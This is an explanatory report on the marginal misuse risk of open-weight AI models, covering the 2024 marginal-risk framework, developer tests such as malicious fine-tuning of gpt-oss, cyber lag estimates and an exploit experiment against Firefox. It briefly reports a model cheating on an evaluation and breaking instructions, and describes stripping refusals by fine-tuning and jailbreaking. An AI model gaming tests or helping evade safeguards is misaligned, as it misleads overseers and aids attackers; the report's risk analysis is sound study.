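# Marginal Risk as Open-Weight AI Models Approach the Frontier

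## The 2024 conclusions and the assumptions behind them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although people often call open-weight models "open source".

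People have argued since at least 2019 about whether, and how much, publishing a model's weights helps criminals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and non-profits, but some worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which build or host open models. The authors found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse and expected the risk to change as models and defences changed.

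Models have changed a great deal since February 2024, when the paper's examples were systems like Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. By December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date) by 93 days on the measure used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Research since February 2024 has not made it obvious whether the paper's conclusions still hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the marginal risk of open models as an open question. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

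### Why nobody can undo a release

Developers can build safeguards against misuse into a model's weights by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further) to refuse certain requests. They can also put safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and bans for abusive accounts. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) therefore treats safeguards as an attribute of the whole system. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model can add its own content filter, but someone who wants harmful output will run the model without one.

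The model's refusals remain, but fine-tuning can easily remove them. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples is enough to undo safety training, and that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argued against opening some future models, points out that fine-tuning can also add harmful skills. Some closed models are vulnerable too, because their developers let customers fine-tune them through the interface, but those developers can monitor what customers do and close their accounts.

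Once a model's weights are openly released, the developer cannot stop someone from misusing it by closing their account. Meta offered its first LLaMA models in early 2023 only to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights soon leaked. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version, and malicious users have good reason to keep the original.

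The largest models still need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But they note that one such group can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Developers can at least delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language models in increasing sizes between February and November 2019 and found no evidence of misuse during that period. Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights.

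### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in words, as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They give no equation. As a gloss on their definition, one could write:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under the baseline

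Expected harm here is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The baseline is whatever the release is compared with. Under this definition, marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. Marginal risk also differs from absolute risk, which is the total risk from a model's capabilities regardless of what else is already available.

The definition allows several baselines. Suppose an open language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen. If the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk compared with the web. Compared with a closed model, the added risk depends on how often the closed model's safeguards would have stopped the user, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that safeguards always work. They also allow hypothetical baselines, such as a restricted release of the same model.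 One model can therefore have several marginal risks, and there is disagreement over which one should decide whether it is released.

Developers have taken up related ideas under other names. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers consider "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. Inferring a difference in harm from this difference in capabilities requires further assumptions about attackers and defences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, also defines a High level for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

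### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a given kind of misuse. For example, they applied the steps to a 2023 study by Julian Hazell on spear phishing, the sending of scam emails tailored to the victim.

The analyst first identifies who the attackers are, what resources they have, and what they would do with the model. Hazell did this clearly, describing low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a language model. The analyst then estimates the existing risk, which is how much damage such scams do without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader estimate. Next, the analyst considers existing defences, such as spam filters and the protections in email services and operating systems. Hazell discussed these only briefly.

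The fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, makes little sense without the first three. A cheaper scam email matters little if the filter catches it whether a person or a model wrote it. The evidence therefore has to show that open models help scammers get past the defences, and Hazell offered none. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders can counter any new risk, since they adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models. Hazell earned partial credit here for discussing AI-based defences. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell, for instance, did not examine his assumption that existing defences would fail.

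### Three different conclusions

The 2024 findings were more mixed than "open models add little risk", and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They judged six of the studies incomplete, and found no adequate evidence of marginal risk in the four on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. Only the seventh, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums studied, and that most of the computer-generated material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models. It also described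 the added burden on investigators who must find real children among increasingly lifelike fakes.

An incomplete study shows neither the presence nor the absence of added risk, and Kapoor and colleagues say that incomplete does not mean flawed. Their review was also small, with one study for each field, and they did not require that a study had set out to compare open models with anything else. For example, the cyberattack study was by Seger and colleagues, who conceded that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks but warned about more capable models likely to arrive in the near future. A lack of recorded incidents is a fair objection to a claim about present risk but a much weaker one to a forecast.

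*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also analyzed automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software, and judged the marginal risk to be low at the time. Attackers already had good tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Its authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. Closed models offered limited protection, because asking a model to find bugs is an ordinary request. Given the same faulty code from a recent security advisory, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the flaw. This single example doesn't show how the two compare on harder problems, but it illustrates why a closed developer would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer. Defenders could use the same models to strengthen their own tools, as Google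 had begun to do in malware analysis.

The analysis was preliminary and covered only vulnerability detection, so it did not conclude that cyber risk overall was low. According to the paper, writing malware would need a separate assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they judged the marginal risk already considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping tools had existed for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images before the newer models arrived. But users could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise could use it. Many of these generators ran on a phone or a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread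 of the underlying models, and saw more promise in acting against specially tailored models and the distribution of the images.

This conclusion depends on image generators, and the ones that cause the harm were already public in 2024. It would hardly change if open language models caught up with closed ones.

### What the cyber conclusion assumes

Kapoor and colleagues stated three assumptions behind the low rating for vulnerability detection: defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, defenders would invest in using those tools, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

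An open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day, so any advantage for defenders has to come from something else. It might come from their better access to the systems they protect, which the authors stress, or from earlier use of stronger closed models. The second advantage can last only as long as the lag, the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

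Investment depends more on budgets and staff than on models. A hospital with old software and no security team gains nothing from a detection tool it never uses. Even when a tool finds a flaw, someone has to write the fix and install it. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The assumption about the balance between attack and defence is the most directly tied to progress in AI. It is also the hardest to test, because it has no threshold for a dramatic change. Seger and colleagues had already predicted that the balance would shift towards attackers as models grew more capable. They argued that open release lets attackers disable safeguards and learn about possible exploits, while fixes for a flawed model are slow to develop and may never reach everyone who runs it.

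### What the paper left out

Kapoor and colleagues did no worked analysis of this kind for biological weapons. In a footnote, they cite two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Researchers use the term uplift for this kind of gain, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that stronger interventions might lie further downstream. The two studies were reasonable evidence about the models of the time but weak support for claims about later ones, and Kapoor and colleagues did not rate the marginal risk of biological misuse as low.

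The paper also acknowledges the limits of its framework, which cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The framework covers known kinds of misuse and leaves out unforeseen dangers. The paper also sets aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control, calling them speculative. A low marginal risk under this framework therefore does not establish that a developer should publish the weights.

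The 2024 conclusions could fail in two ways. New evidence might show that open models do add risk over a stated baseline, for example through documented attacks that would have been harder without them, or experiments that compare people using an open model with people using the alternatives. Alternatively, one of the cyber assumptions might no longer hold, which would not prove that the risk is now high but would remove the reason for calling it low. Higher test scores alone would not establish either failure, because the baseline may have risen just as fast. For sexual imagery, the conclusion that open models add risk would fail if defences had improved enough to make the added risk small.

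## What developers found when they tested their own open models

Before an open-weight model's weights are public, only its developer can test it or arrange for others to test it. Several developers have published such tests since 2024, using different baselines. Most measured what a model can do but did not estimate how much harm would follow, so they covered only part of the six steps.

### Llama 3.1 405B

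In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight language model. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two uplift studies, which compared what people could do with the model to what they could do with the internet alone.

For the cyber study, researchers divided 62 Meta employees who had volunteered into experts and novices, based on their experience of offensive security. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. Neither group completed significantly more of the attack with the model's help. Any benefit from practice should have improved results on the second challenge, when participants had the model, so the finding is a little more convincing. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest gain.

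The chemical and biological study gave pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some pairs had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control pairs used only the internet. The rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, consult a library of scientific papers and run code. Experts then scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the chemical and biological scenarios separately, and concluded that the release carried a low risk of increasing such attacks.

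These studies specified the attackers and measured what people achieved against a stated baseline of web access, so they come close to the evidence of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. But they have two large gaps. They assessed plans on paper, which leaves out the laboratory work, where many attempts would presumably fail. Participants also used the models as Meta supplied them, whereas a capable attacker might first train the model further.

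### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The accompanying paper describes a stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness but reports no tests of misuse. DeepSeek published a safety assessment eight months later, in September, with a revised version of the paper in *Nature*. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an external risk control system added. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, that its stronger reasoning could make such content more practical, and that fine-tuning could weaken its protections.

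Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for mathematics, coding and many languages, but none for biological or cyber misuse. Later that year the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. These classifiers do not measure what someone could do with the Qwen3 weights.

DeepSeek's assessment mainly measured how often R1 gives unsafe answers. That helps a business decide whether to deploy R1, but it does not establish what the model adds beyond what the web and earlier open models already provide. OpenAI needed a baseline for its own release in August 2025, a month before DeepSeek's assessment appeared, so it tested both companies' models itself.

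### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cyber, and that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

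*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the experiments behind those answers. The paper criticizes developers of recent open models for estimating harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could make the model do. It cites Llama 3 as an example, although Meta had also run studies with people. OpenAI therefore trained its own model to develop harmful abilities before releasing it, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

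The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Such an attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The test was demanding for 2025, especially because OpenAI used its own most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have had.

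Malicious fine-tuning took two forms. Anti-refusal training brought the refusal rate for unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Domain-specific training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

For the closed baseline, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. They in effect assumed that an attacker could get o3's full help by jailbreaking it (tricking it past its safeguards) or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If o3's safeguards would have stopped some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk relative to o3 than this comparison suggests. The open baseline included DeepSeek R1-0528 (an updated R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

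Fine-tuning for biology raised many of the scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four main tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that written instructions tend to omit) and trailed it on the other three. It outscored human experts on long written questions but did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

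The rival open models scored close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of these tests. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on protocol questions, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long written questions. On a new troubleshooting test, gpt-oss did significantly better than the rivals both before and after the fine-tuning.

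SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, so the results show a lead over only one open model. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

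The main weakness of this comparison, which the researchers acknowledged, is that they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals. If the same training had raised R1's scores on SecureBio's tests by 5 points, gpt-oss's lead would have disappeared. The mismatch therefore tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's finding that the difference was small. The absolute risk is harder to judge, because the open models already available may have been more dangerous than their scores indicated, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a worst-case assessment of its own model.

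The study also gives some evidence on whether removing training data makes a model safer. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related data in gpt-oss's early training. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the data therefore seems to have made little difference.

To test cyber capabilities, OpenAI used competition hacking puzzles and five cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps into an attack. Four of the ranges were easy and one was of medium difficulty. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 overall and, without help, scored 0% on the ranges. OpenAI had no human results for comparison but expected a security professional to solve every range and most of the puzzles.

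OpenAI considered only biology when it asked whether it would be advancing the open frontier, and the answer might have been less reassuring for cybersecurity. In later results from NIST, the US standards agency, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 35.5% for R1-0528. It also led by about six points on CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test. A model can be far from hacking autonomously and still be better at hacking than an open model that attackers already have.

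OpenAI described the attacker in unusual detail and compared the model with several baselines. It did not estimate how many attacks would get past existing defences. The researchers presented their results as one input to a decision, alongside threat models and safeguards.

### What "below High" meant in 2025

OpenAI's framework rated a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. A model below that threshold could still help people with some expertise, or help novices a little. The threshold was no longer far off in August 2025, because OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

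OpenAI considered all existing frontier models well below High capability in cyber. Its researchers reasoned that a good score on the puzzles and ranges would not prove High capability, but a poor score was strong evidence that a model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own. This argument applies only to models that score poorly on such tests.

The rating therefore does not apply to later open models, which start out more capable and may gain more from further training. A small difference from the previous open model also does not guarantee a small total risk, because small steps can add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned. By August 2026, one open-weight developer had postponed publishing its model's weights because it was worried about the model's hacking ability.

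### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay, while Z.AI tested it and strengthened its safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher cited in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

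Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. It had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In the model card, Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The card also gives scores for other open and closed models:

| Test (score, %) | GLM-5.3 (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
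|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting real flaws | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The models differ little at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scores well below the two closed models at exploiting them, but 22 points above Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. On these figures, GLM-5.3 would give an attacker who already had Kimi K3 a little more help with finding flaws and much more with exploiting them.

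GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The two have the same base model, so the gain came entirely from further training. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers had expected further training to bring only targeted improvements to gpt-oss, because it had already had so much of the same kind of training. Few attackers could match Z.AI's skill and resources, but its result is a good reason to test what a model could do after further training as well as what it can do at release.

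The model card contains no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, so it is unclear what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything in response. Z.AI added filters for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were easy to bypass in tests at Anthropic, a rival developer. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

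The licence does little to change this. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.AI, explained its terms when the weights came out on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Users may fine-tune the model and use it commercially. A security review is compulsory only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

Z.AI's case for release rested largely on benefits to defenders. It reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. Axios also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American frontier models hindered its work. These benefits are real, but Z.AI did not estimate whether they would outweigh the help to attackers.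 Two weeks is also little time to repair widely used software, and is much shorter than the 93-day lag Raschka found between open-weight models and the frontier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed data

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI instead removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

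In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks and a similar version without the precautions solved 90.5%, so the released model failed twice as often. But Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model thus kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

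One likely reason is that hacking draws on general coding ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Another is that leaving hacking material out of the new model's training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top.

How much capability K3.1 Pro adds on this test depends on which model it is compared with. The released version adds a great deal over K3, but it does not beat DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The unfiltered version would have. Moonshot also points out that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, but that is a looser standard, because an open model could meet it even if it were far better at hacking than every other open model.

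The test also does not show how easily an attacker could restore the missing skill. Anyone can now download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face and, with enough hardware and expertise, train them on hacking tasks. To estimate the worst case, Moonshot would have to do that itself and report the score, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Even then, the share of flaws a model exploits in a controlled environment would not measure how much it helps a person attack a defended network. A study like Meta's would come closer if people attempted the same task with K3.1 Pro and with V4.1-Flash.

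## Outside evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons

OpenAI, Z.AI and Moonshot chose which tests to run on their own models and which results to publish. In 2026, government institutes and non-profits also tested open-weight models. Their results can be used to check the three assumptions behind the low 2024 rating for vulnerability detection, which concern defenders' access to tools, their investment in using them, and the balance between attack and defence. The outside tests for biology mostly measure whether models can answer questions correctly and whether they refuse to answer.

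### How long the defenders' lead lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, and the strongest have always been closed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released that June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

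One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part used cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

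| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Progress on The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of one run on the range | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025. That slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, since V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall on a range because it plans badly over long tasks, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

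The study's ranges contain no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals hardly affected the testing. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI simply asked again.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Two governments got the same result using different tests, so the figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly solid.

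The price difference may matter as much as the lag. A range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI about $85. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These are list prices, and the closed models were not the newest. But an attacker who can make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5 does not need an equally good model.

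In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag for a newer model. It placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber tests. The two estimates may not conflict, although the longer lag seems surprising given that GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws.

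AISI and Epoch may have counted from different dates. AISI measured from one model's release to the other's. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If Epoch was counting back from October, the gap between releases was only 4 to 5 months, because Z.AI had launched GLM-5.3 about two months earlier.

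A lag in months is also a crude measure when the frontier moves in jumps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. An open model that scores just below them is matched to the closed models that came before them, so its lag can look long even if it has almost caught up. GLM-5.3 may be such a case. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting real flaws, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The set-ups differed somewhat, since CAISI got 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and Z.AI got 24.4%, but not by enough to make the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 large.

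The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 matches closed models at finding flaws, but in a six-hour test of building exploits it completed 130 tasks while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. An index that gives more weight to exploitation will therefore show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Cheating can also distort scores. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

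Figures for general ability are a poor substitute for evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag in general ability of four months as of May 2026, and Raschka's December figure is shorter.

### Using the lag to prepare

A lag between closed and open-weight models helps defenders only if they use it. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Instead of selling it to everyone, Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model that would find the same ones. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI runs a similar early-access programme, Daybreak. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch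 Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which is some outward sign that early access was having an effect.

The programme mainly protects the software its members examine, and flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Defenders also had little time before attackers gained similar capabilities. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that malicious users now had access to a similarly capable model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in that conclusion, but the ExploitBench scores also support it.

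The first assumption therefore still holds in a weaker form. Some defenders have better tools than attackers for a matter of months, because developers restrict who may use the model. Once a developer opens a closed model to ordinary customers, attackers can sign up too.

### Firefox and the cost of slow updates

The second assumption was that defenders would invest in using the best detection tools. An experiment by Epoch suggests that detection is no longer defenders' main weakness, at least for a well-run project like Firefox.

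Firefox's code is public, so when Mozilla fixes a security flaw in the browser, anyone can see the fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval, known as the patch gap. The researchers gave the model only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

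GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No company hosting the model, including Z.AI, blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and few such hackers have $100,000 to spend before their first attack works. A criminal group might have that much money, and it could then reuse what it had built.

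GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome after Epoch had spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox all needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

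The experiment cannot show how much of this danger comes from open weights, because Ament and colleagues report no comparison group, such as human hackers, an older open model or a closed model working on the same six versions. Their result shows what GLM-5.3 can do, not its marginal risk. They also state that they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

The nearest comparison is Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which studies flaws that already have a fix. Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. It also built 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. When Anthropic switched off their safeguards, its publicly sold models also built exploits, though fewer. The Firefox result is not directly comparable to GLM-5.3's 6 out of 6 versions, because GLM-5.3 could choose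 the most promising flaw in each version and its task had a different goal. But the study makes it unlikely that GLM-5.3 was the first model with this ability. Its release plausibly made the ability available without safeguards or vetting.

This case complicates the investment assumption because Mozilla had already found the flaws and written the fixes, and the attacker used those fixes as leads. If programmes like Glasswing produce thousands more fixes, attackers will have thousands more leads unless updates also arrive faster. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome have both invested in faster delivery by moving to weekly updates, but a week is still much longer than the 12 hours in this case.

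Most organisations are slower than browser makers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI, who argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot change that quickly.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Official reports from the autumn describe actual attacks rather than experiments. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a statement about criminals' use of "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through the stages of an attack, and their makers intended them for authorised security testing. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal,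 2026) reports that some attacks knocked services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network for later use.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks being widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to models through the models' programming interfaces. The NCSC gave no breakdown between open models and resellers. Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably buy resold access instead, but nobody has published an estimate of how many would do so or how much more it would cost them.

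The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability but changed the speed, scale, persistence and price of attacks. This is consistent with many organisations never having made the basic investments that the second assumption requires. It is weaker evidence for a dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence, since an organisation that installs its updates is still reasonably well protected. Expected harm can still rise, because cheaper attacks let attackers try old techniques on many more targets.

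The total number of attacks may not have gone up. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* in early October that cyber incidents in Epoch's data had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The NCSC counted AI-assisted attacks, which could increase while the total stays level if criminals are automating what they used to do by hand. The rise may also have come too late to appear in Epoch's data.

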